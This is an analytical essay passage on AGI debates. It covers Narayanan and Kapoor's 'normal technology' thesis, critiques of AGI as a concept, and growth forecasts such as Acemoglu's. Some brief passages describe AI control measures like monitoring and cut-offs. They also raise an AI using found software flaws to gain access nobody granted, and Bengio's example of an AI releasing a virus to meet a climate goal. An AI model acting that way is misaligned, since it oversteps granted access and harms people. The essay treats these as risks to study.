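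At that pace, it would take another 13 years for every firm to use AI. This is a rough estimate, because adoption rarely follows a straight line, but it would be slower than the adoption of ChatGPT and faster than that of electric motors. The share of firms using AI also gives a three-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. The 62% may include people who have only once asked a chatbot for a recipe. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests that firms' use of AI, and what they pay for it, could be a better sign of its economic value.

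Neither figure measures hours of use, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor think matters. Their own figure for work hours is from 2024, before many people had AI agents that could carry out long tasks, so it is probably too low now.

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, and software has few regulatory barriers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if capable AI led to mass layoffs anywhere, it should have done so in software. They argue that it hasn't, because a programmer's job is a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI has compressed the middle layer, writing the code, but people still have to decide what to build and turn the result into something customers can rely on.

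They also examine layoffs that companies or reporters blamed on AI. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 in April after an activist investor demanded savings. Intuit cut 3,000 in May, and its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with it.

This is fairly strong evidence that a profession can hand over much of its central task without collapsing, at least at first. It doesn't justify the "won't" in the title. Companies could respond by hiring fewer beginners, which wouldn't show up as layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that better AI alone won't automate deciding and delivering. Anthropic disputes this, arguing that models can pick up much of the judgement people now supply. AI may learn to decide what to build if that is mainly a skill, but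 a more capable model won't help if the customer needs a person to hold responsible when the software fails.

The programmers' case also shows that the third stage can be short. People may adopt a product within a year or two when it works well, fits their existing tools and faces little regulation. Most of the delay would then have to come from the fourth stage.

### Why no threshold would bring a sudden change

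In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. People often compare the pursuit of AGI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The bomb was a good milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and because it changed the world at once. They think people could doubt whether AGI had been achieved, and that it would not change the world immediately.

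Some people who make this case imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run programs. The improved model would be superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess program. It might meet several definitions of AGI and still fail at many real jobs, since companies have to make AI useful in one field at a time. Automation could then reach law, farming and nursing in different decades, without a single day when AGI arrived.

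They also think we could recognise AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines it, only in retrospect. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, and no laboratory test of the system can determine that.

The argument works less well against an AI that could take over someone's job. A newly hired accountant learns the firm's systems, asks her colleagues where things are, and is useful within a few weeks, without the firm having to reorganise. An AI that could do the same through the same email account wouldn't have to wait for a reorganisation either. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such "drop-in replacements", and say firms would still have to evaluate them carefully and fit them into existing work. But firms do that with new employees too, and it doesn't take decades.

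Their better answer is that no such system exists, and AI's low scores on whole freelance projects support it. But that is a claim about what AI can do, and they wanted an argument that would hold however capable AI became. Learning one's way around a workplace is itself an ability, so if AI acquired it, some of the barriers in the last two stages would shrink.

AI can also spread through new firms, without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which argues that AI may improve itself but institutions won't adopt it any sooner as a result. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of new businesses driving out old ones. An insurer that started with AI wouldn't have to persuade its managers to give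 up their departments. It would still need a licence, capital and customers who trusted it, so this route is quicker in lightly regulated trades. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs.

They are most open to being wrong about recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, because it needs computing power, real-world data and new ideas. Even if it did, they expect products and adoption to move at human speed. But they concede that such a speed-up is possible and could make some effects sudden, and they say in their guide that it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

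A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is a normal technology, because effects may well be gradual at first whatever comes later. This seems logically right, so the adoption figures so far are compatible with both views. The electrification of factories gives some reason to expect the slow phase to last, but only if AI resembles electricity in the relevant ways.

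### Intelligence and power

Many warnings about AGI assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could take control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the ability to solve a given task correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan defended this distinction in October 2026 on *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

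Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes capability with power. An AI that can work out the best way to run a power station has a capability, but it gets power over the station when somebody connects it to the controls. Amodei's definition includes proving theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which people would have to allow the AI to do.

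"AI as Normal Technology" proposes letting AI capabilities grow while restricting what AI systems can access. Engineers already have many ways to do this, including audits, continuous monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program access only to what it needs. The paper predicts that more and more human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

They expect businesses to want such controls, because unreliable AI loses money. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most cautious and came out ahead, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. But they admit that social media went differently, because harm was hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act. They also leave military AI out of the analysis, which is a large omission because armies may have the strongest reasons to let machines act without waiting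 for a person.

The distinction between capability and power is hardest to maintain in computer security. An AI that was good enough at finding flaws in programs could use them to enter systems that nobody meant to open to it, and so gain some power without anyone granting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. They accept chess as an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

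Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never treated biology as the limit, since people forecast better with better polls and tools, including AI. This clears up the misunderstanding but makes the prediction harder to test, because a human team that can use the best available AI should rarely do worse than that AI alone, even if the people contribute nothing.

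### Resilience instead of restriction

If there is no single moment at which AI becomes dangerous, governments have little reason to build policy around one. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it wherever it starts. They would have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people who report security flaws, and help schools and hospitals test their defences. They also support early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

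They oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands by requiring licences to build it or banning models that anyone can download. They think this would concentrate the market and create a single point of failure, since one leaked model could undo the policy. They acknowledge a dilemma, because freely available models would make an uncontrollable superintelligence harder to contain if one were possible. They therefore prioritise measures that would help whether or not such a superintelligence is possible.

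The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not their argument about safety. They replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and agreed that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". This concession is important because the four stages delay a hospital that wants to use AI but do not protect it from a criminal who uses AI to attack it.

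Their case for safety therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up. They point to programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly a tool for defence because companies used them to find and fix flaws in their own products. At one stage during this change, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

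Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions on the best models would delay wide access to similar ones by a few months at most. They also say that the American government has done little to improve resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate. That weakens their case against restrictions, because a few months could be valuable to a hospital that hasn't started preparing. They grant that limiting access might help in the short run, but they want the main effort to go into resilience.

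By November 2026 they were giving more attention to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the original essay covered only briefly. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

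Kapoor and colleagues also say that many AI chief executives hold a view that often ignores the organisational and legal obstacles to change. As an example, they link to Amodei's essay forecasting a compressed century. This is unfair to Amodei, who spends much of the essay on such obstacles. Their own example is drug development. Like Amodei, they want people to find out how to make testing faster, rather than only point out that clinical trials take years.

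## The case that AGI is a poor concept that serves its promoters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to matter less than its promoters say. Other critics object to the idea itself. They argue that AGI is an incoherent concept, that it is a bad aim for research, and that talk of it mainly serves the companies that say they are building it. People often conflate these three complaints, but someone can accept one and reject the others. Alchemists, for example, developed useful laboratory methods while pursuing a confused goal, and a drug company's claim that its drug works is sometimes true even though the company profits from saying so.

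### Disputed ideas of intelligence

In an essay for *Science*, Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that many AI developers think of intelligence differently from the people who study it in humans and animals. Developers often treat it as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, as Legg and Hutter did, and assume a machine could keep gaining more of it. Most cognitive scientists, she writes, would not accept that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased in this way. They see a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly suited to a particular way of life. Human thinking also seems to depend on having a body and emotions, and on learning from other people.

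She uses this picture to question recursive self-improvement. People can't rewire their own brains to become cleverer, but they have become more capable together by building schools, libraries and computers. If machine intelligence is similarly complicated, a machine might have no easy way to improve itself by editing its own software.

Mitchell also points out that the goal has narrowed. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth group, as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Greasing a car turned out to be very hard, and later definitions of AGI mostly cover only "cognitive" tasks. Many researchers who study biological intelligence doubt that anyone can separate those tasks from the rest of intelligence and put them in a machine without a body.

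Some of these objections are weaker against the newer definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both describe a profile of separate abilities, which is much closer to Mitchell's picture than a single scale is. The evidence about bodies concerns how human minds develop, so it doesn't establish what every mind requires. Mitchell recalls that scholars once expected chess, translation and conversation to require general human-level intelligence, and were wrong each time. The belief that intelligence requires a body could turn out to be wrong too. As for self-improvement, an AI can improve the training of its successor without understanding its own network, much as farmers bred better wheat without knowing about genes.

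Her point about evidence is harder to answer. Most claims about what AGI will do rest on intuition, and intuitions about intelligence have often been wrong. She suggests that a science of AI might resemble astrobiology, which needs general principles because it has to make predictions about life nobody has seen. But astrobiologists also lack an agreed definition of life and still know roughly what to look for, so the lack of a definition makes AGI hard to study but not meaningless.

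### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, goes further than Mitchell. On a podcast in December 2025, when he was about to leave Meta, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, we feel general because we don't notice the problems we can't think about. He gave the example of chess, at which he said people "suck" because they can't hold enough branching sequences of moves in memory.

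Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis used "general" to mean able, in theory, to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and today's large AI models to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure that can be written as exact steps. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

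LeCun and three colleagues answered at greater length two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people are general even in Hassabis's sense, because people have limited memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

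A small example shows why both sides can sound right. Suppose a clerk sorts forms into two piles, and each form has 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to fill in the form. A sorting rule assigns each of them to a pile, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the clerk could never work one out from a few examples, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out. But the clerk could apply any rule with a 350-page book that gave a Y or an N for every possible form, which is what Hassabis means by enough memory.

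People's inability to learn rules without patterns hardly matters, though, because nobody needs those rules. It would matter much more if people couldn't learn useful things, but a species that evolved to gather food now builds airliners, which supports Hassabis. His comparison with Turing machines is weaker, because a laptop is also approximately a Turing machine and nobody thinks it has general intelligence. People can learn a great many things in a reasonable time, and that ability is a matter of degree, as Chollet said in 2019.

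Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. Three coin tosses have eight possible sequences, for example, and any rule for guessing the third toss from the first two is right in exactly four of them. A method can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But the world is full of patterns, so a method that relies on them could still do well at nearly everything people care about.

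The practical disagreement is about whether to build specialised or general systems. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems such as AlphaFold to outperform general ones, because a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry must divide its capacity between them. This seems right about the prediction itself, but a general system could run AlphaFold, just as a biologist does. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this when they suggest combining specialists into larger systems.

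In place of AGI, they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. This is a more ambitious goal than most definitions of AGI. They insist that a good definition must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they would measure this kind of AI by how fast it learns. But they don't define what counts as a useful task, so researchers can't yet say which tasks to time.

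LeCun therefore objects largely to the word. In a talk covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said he hated the term AGI and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", but he thought human-level machines were possible and desirable. He expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, as a commenter noted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and most people would call that AGI.

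His doubts about current methods are a separate matter, and Hassabis shares some of them. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both men said today's language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it, though The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he said AGI is possible within five years.

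### Whether researchers should aim for AGI

Even a coherent idea can be a bad goal for a whole field. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They think these traps exist throughout AI research and that talk of AGI makes each one worse. The examples in the table are theirs.

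| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share a goal | News reports and marketing that repeat claims about AGI uncritically |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute | Calling a model's ability to link objects with their visual context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Political and ethical choices pass for technical ones | Universal intelligence, presented without asking which abilities are desirable |
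| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides what researchers pursue | Competing for the top score on popular benchmarks |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Papers that claim generality without defining it |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have little say | Claims that AI can replace specialists, reported without asking the specialists |

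Generality debt is perhaps the most useful of these ideas. A team that builds a tool for reading chest X-rays has to decide which diseases it should detect and how many missed cases are acceptable. If the team builds a general assistant instead, it can leave those decisions to the hospital that buys it, where someone will have to make them, probably later and with less knowledge of how the system works.

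The value choices in a definition can also be easy to overlook. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", so a system could meet the definition without helping an unpaid carer for an elderly parent. The earlier paper *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) examines such choices in definitions of AGI and human-level AI, and calls for more democratic ways of deciding what future machine intelligence should be like.

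Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state much more specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them. For example, the field could spread computing power more evenly over different approaches instead of putting most of it into the pursuit of AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that researchers can fix the goal of AGI by defining it better. They think the goal appeals to people largely because it promises a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word carries so much cultural weight that careful definitions can't stop others from using it for hype. They do credit Morris and colleagues with separating several disagreements that earlier definitions had mixed together, and they admit that they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids the traps they describe.

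Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field does want a single goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is vaguer than AGI, since almost any company could claim to pursue it, and OpenAI's mission is already to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They would answer that there are established ways to find out whether a technology helps the people who use it. Those methods work for a particular product with particular users, so the field would still rely mostly on specific goals rather than the single broad one.

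The history they cite also gives some support to the other side. They recall that for decades researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, while industry invested in expert systems. They offer this as a warning against everyone crowding into one approach. But AGI was once unfashionable too, and a field that followed their advice about pluralism would have let a few people pursue it. By their principles it still should, and their complaint applies only when AGI takes most of the money and attention. Trying to build general systems has also produced useful results, since the same language model can translate a letter, explain a contract and fix a program. AlphaFold is harder to assign to either side, because a company that aims at AGI built it to do one specific job.

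### Untestable systems and the argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, published a harsher criticism in 2024. They make one argument about engineering and another about history, and the engineering argument doesn't depend on the historical one.

Engineers normally test a product against its intended use. An inspector can load a lift past its limit and check that the brakes hold, because everyone knows what a lift is for. A system that is supposed to do anything has no defined set of uses, so nobody can write tests to match. Gebru and Torres's paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. A summary by Jaiswal (2025) says the paper calls for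 researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

People are general too, and we license them for particular jobs. A hospital tests whether a surgeon can operate, not everything else she might do, and it could approve a general AI system for one task at a time. But licensing works partly because surgeons are alike enough for us to assume that anyone who passed the exams also knows not to leave in the middle of an operation. We don't know what we can safely leave untested in a new kind of machine. So Gebru and Torres have a good argument against declaring a general system safe for everything, but it doesn't rule out every use of one.

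Their historical argument concerns seven overlapping movements, which they call the "TESCREAL bundle" after the initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres describes transhumanism, the idea of using technology to radically enhance people, as the backbone of the bundle.

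Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children. In the twentieth century, eugenicists developed transhumanism, which aimed to go beyond humanity. Modern transhumanists formed new communities from the late 1980s, and people from these communities, with billionaires who share their vision, have driven the pursuit of AGI. Gebru and Torres say discriminatory attitudes persisted throughout. They cite offensive statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism, and a preoccupation with IQ. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

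Ben Goertzel fits this history well. He wrote a Cosmist manifesto, and he liked the word "general" partly because it echoed IQ testing. McCarthy's group fits less well, because it set out to build machines with human abilities in 1955, decades before the first organised transhumanist movement. Gebru thinks AI had eugenicist undertones from the beginning, but people have many other reasons to want a thinking machine, including curiosity and profit.

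Defenders of these movements object to the grouping. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* argues that the label caricatures a varied set of ideas and attributes the worst views of any member to everyone. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a polemic, objects that Gebru portrays people as obsessed with building AGI when they have spent their careers warning about it. Torres's answer is that the enthusiasts and the "doomers" want much the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. That may describe many of them, but a scientist can fear AGI without wanting that future.

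More importantly, where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers routinely use when they look for racial bias in AI. Whether anyone can build AGI, and whether it would be safe, depends on facts about machines. The history could still help to explain why so many people took the goal for granted, which is what Gebru and Torres set out to answer. It might also help researchers decide where to look for prejudice. But if an AI system treats disabled people badly, the evidence is its behaviour, which would be just as bad if its developers had never heard of transhumanism.

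### Money, present harms and influence over policy

Critics who say that AGI serves its promoters usually argue that the promise of AGI attracts investment, makes present harms look unimportant, and gives companies a special say in public policy.

Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the "economic arrangements" of those trying to build it, and cites the reported profit target in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that both the promises and the warnings of doom help sell products that do much less than either suggests. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that some people consider AGI little more than a marketing term.

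In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), the *MIT Technology Review* journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI with belief in a conspiracy theory. He writes that a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "is not a technology. It's a dream". He quotes the ethicist Shannon Vallor, who points out that computers and the internet existed when people promoted them as the future, whereas AGI does not exist. Because nobody can try AGI as doubters could try the internet, its promoters can credit it with almost any benefit. The anthropologist Jeremy Cohen, quoted in HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), sees magical thinking in the popular image of AGI.

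Comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory is only partly fair. Conspiracy theorists believe that powerful people are hiding something, but AI companies announce their plans publicly. It can also be reasonable to expect a machine that doesn't exist yet, as some engineers expected aeroplanes in 1900. Conspiracy theories are irrational because no evidence can count against them. Some believers in AGI make their belief just as hard to disprove by moving the date whenever a prediction fails, but others have named abilities that anyone can check for.

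The claim about present harms is easier to support with examples. Gebru told Time that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved. She called this part of an effort to hide poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares the leading companies to colonial empires, which justified taking land and labour by saying they were bringing civilisation. In her account, the mission of building AGI for humanity serves as a similar justification. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News, more mildly, that a focus on imminent AGI could obscure what AI is already doing to society.

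AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If AGI might cure cancer, a town's objection to a data centre's water use can look petty. If AGI might also be dangerous, the government needs advice from people who understand it, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate.

However, some people believed in AGI long before they could make money from it. Mitchell told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that the term became popular around 2000 among computer scientists who were frustrated by how narrow their field had become. Lawfare notes that Ray Kurzweil, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed a loosely shared vision of transformative AI long before ChatGPT. Gebru herself remembers when such people were "fringe" and many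 in the field laughed at them.

This is good evidence that the early believers were sincere, but it explains less about why the belief spread. It could have spread without anyone lying, because investors can choose which sincere people to fund and will naturally prefer those whose beliefs imply a large return. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that researchers now find it hard to avoid these ideas because that is where the money comes from.

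Warnings from people outside the companies, who don't need to sell chatbots, are a stronger reply. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, has warned that an AI told to fix climate change might release a virus to reduce the human population, because its instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

AI Now answers that those who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. This may be partly right, since investors can take a warning that a technology could be enormously powerful as a sign that it could be enormously valuable. But that claim is about the effect of the warnings, and people can help an industry without meaning to. If critics treat every promise and every warning as advertising, nothing a believer in AGI says could count against the critics' theory, which is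 the fault Heaven finds in conspiracy theories. A better test of motive is whether companies change what they say or do about AGI when money is at stake.

### What would remain if highly capable systems arrived

If a developer released a system that could do any desk job as well as an experienced employee and learn a new one in a few weeks, Heaven could no longer call AGI a dream, and the doubts that Mitchell reports about minds without bodies would look mistaken. Her objection to a single scale might hold up, because the system could excel at accounting and still be worse than most children at telling when someone was upset. LeCun could still say that the system wasn't truly general, and he might be right, but that would matter to few of the people who had lost their jobs to it.

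If researchers built AGI, the complaint that the concept is too vague to guide research would be much weaker, since they would have succeeded despite the vagueness. The question of who chose the goal would matter more. Even if a system can do a benefits officer's job, someone must still decide whether it should determine who gets benefits, and engineers have no special authority to answer that. The argument about testing would also matter more, because a system with more uses has more ways to fail, and people would be relying on it for more important things.

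The workers who had labelled its training data would still have earned low wages. The companies' influence over policy would probably grow, because it would no longer depend on promises. A government that used one company's system to collect taxes and run hospitals would find it hard to regulate that company, whether or not anyone still called the system AGI.

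## Would AGI speed up growth and research?

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from about 1% more output over a decade to growth that keeps accelerating until it reaches physical limits. The forecasters agree on much of the economics. They differ mainly over how much of the work machines will be able to do, and especially over whether that includes research.

### Acemoglu's estimate

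The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated the best-known low forecast in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate the productivity gain from a technology, multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if a school spends 5% of its budget on meals and the meals become 20% cheaper, the school saves 1% of its budget.

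Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years by cutting costs by about 14% on about 4.6% of tasks. He based both inputs on earlier studies. Roughly a fifth of American work looked exposed to AI, and he assumed employers would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that fifth within the decade. Experiments with early AI assistants suggested a saving of about 27% on labour, which makes up a little over half the cost of a task. According to MIT Sloan, the effect on GDP is slightly larger, at about 1%, compared with Goldman Sachs's forecast of 7% for the world economy.

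Some of these inputs are now out of date because AI has improved. On GDPval, using GPT-5 and redoing any inadequate work saved about a tenth of a professional's time. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 Pro gives a saving of 46% if ties with the professional's work count as good enough, and 32% if they don't. If firms saved 46% of the labour on all of the fifth of work exposed to AI, productivity would rise by about 5% over the decade (0.2 × 0.46 × 0.54). That is more than seven times Acemoglu's figure, but only about half a percentage point a year.

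AGI would change the inputs much more. Suppose it could do all desk work at a tenth of the present cost, and that desk work makes up 40% of all costs. Multiplying the 90% saving by the 40% share gives a gain of 36%. But the theorem is accurate only for small changes, so for one this large it is better to use prices. Goods that cost $100 would cost $64, so the same resources could produce 56% more of them. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4.5% a year to growth, a very large increase for a rich country. The extra growth would then end, because no task can become more than 100% cheaper.

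For growth to stay high, AI would have to keep producing new methods and products, which Acemoglu's paper largely leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a paper on all of AI's economic effects can't dismiss the most important ones in a sentence. It argues that even a mild change, such as research fields relying more on computing, could double productivity growth. This is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but it applies less to the 0.66% estimate, which was reasonable for the tools Acemoglu had evidence about.

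### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

Simple multiplication also leaves out how tasks depend on one another. A bottleneck is a step that stays slow and limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become. Its severity depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, since extra wheels are no use without frames. With an elasticity above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

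Consider a clinic with two equally important kinds of task, diagnosis and nursing, and an elasticity of 0.5. Its output is:

Output = 2 / (1/D + 1/N)

D is the amount of diagnosis and N the amount of nursing. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes diagnosis ten times as plentiful while nursing stays at 1, output rises to 1.82. A hundred times as much diagnosis gives 1.98. Even unlimited diagnosis would only double output.

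That assumes the amount of nursing stays the same. If everyone who used to diagnose patients retrained as a nurse, there would be twice as much nursing, and output could reach 4. In this example, retraining people adds as much as the AI did, which helps to explain why gains can take so long to appear. The clinic's output would still have a limit, but an elasticity of 1 would remove it. A hundred times as much diagnosis would then give ten times the output, and further increases would keep helping. Nobody knows the elasticity between the work AI will do and the work it won't, so economists can get very different forecasts from similar assumptions about the technology.

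In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones find support in economic history for the lower numbers. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, they shrank as a share of the economy, and growth came to depend more on services that were harder to improve. A similar rule in computing, Amdahl's law, limits how much faster a whole program can run when only part of it speeds up. Once Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

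### What firms have got out of AI so far

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because researchers can count both the work done and the products released. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

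The clinic's formula fits these numbers fairly well. If coding is a third of the work behind a release and the rest doesn't change, 2.8 times as much coding gives 27% more releases. Alternatively, some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody intended to release, or the releases may come later. The downloads suggest a further limit, the time users have to find and try new programs.

Results for whole companies are harder to interpret. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. But productivity can rise without raising earnings. If every insurer in a market processes claims more cheaply, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

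Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is twice the gain Acemoglu predicted over a decade, but far below the 10% annual growth Nadella wanted to see.

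We can't use these findings to predict what AGI would do, because they describe AI that does part of the work while people do the rest. We should expect modest gains from such AI whether or not AGI would transform the economy. Even if software releases had risen by 180% along with coding, we would know only that programmers had few other bottlenecks, not what would happen in an economy that no longer needed programmers. Economists have to rely on theory to study such an economy.

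### If machines could do every task

Aghion, Jones and Jones also work out what would happen if machines could do every task in production, including making more machines. The number of workers would no longer limit output, so the economy could grow as fast as it could build machines.

Suppose machines worth $100 produce $50 of goods a year. If people reinvest a fifth of that, they get $10 of new machines, and if $5 of old ones wear out, the stock grows by 5% a year. Now suppose an invention makes the machines twice as productive. The same machines produce $100 of goods, people reinvest $20, and the stock grows by 15% a year. If the machines can run without workers, the invention raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in an ordinary economy growth is faster only until there are too few workers to run more machines.

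If machines do the research as well, more machines bring more inventions, and growth can speed up without people's help. In some versions of the model, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which is impossible, so something outside the model would have to prevent this. Growth speeds up only if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement.

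In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo focuses more on what happens to workers. He assumes that AGI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He divides work into bottleneck work, which is necessary for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. Generating electricity is presumably bottleneck work, and acting in live theatre is probably supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Once that bottleneck work is automated, growth depends on how fast computing power expands.

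In Restrepo's model, wages approach the cost of the computing that would do the same work, and workers' share of national income falls towards zero. Anthropic's research agents used about $22.50 of computing an hour. If that bought the same amount of research as an hour of a person's time, no employer would have a reason to pay the person more than $22.50 an hour.

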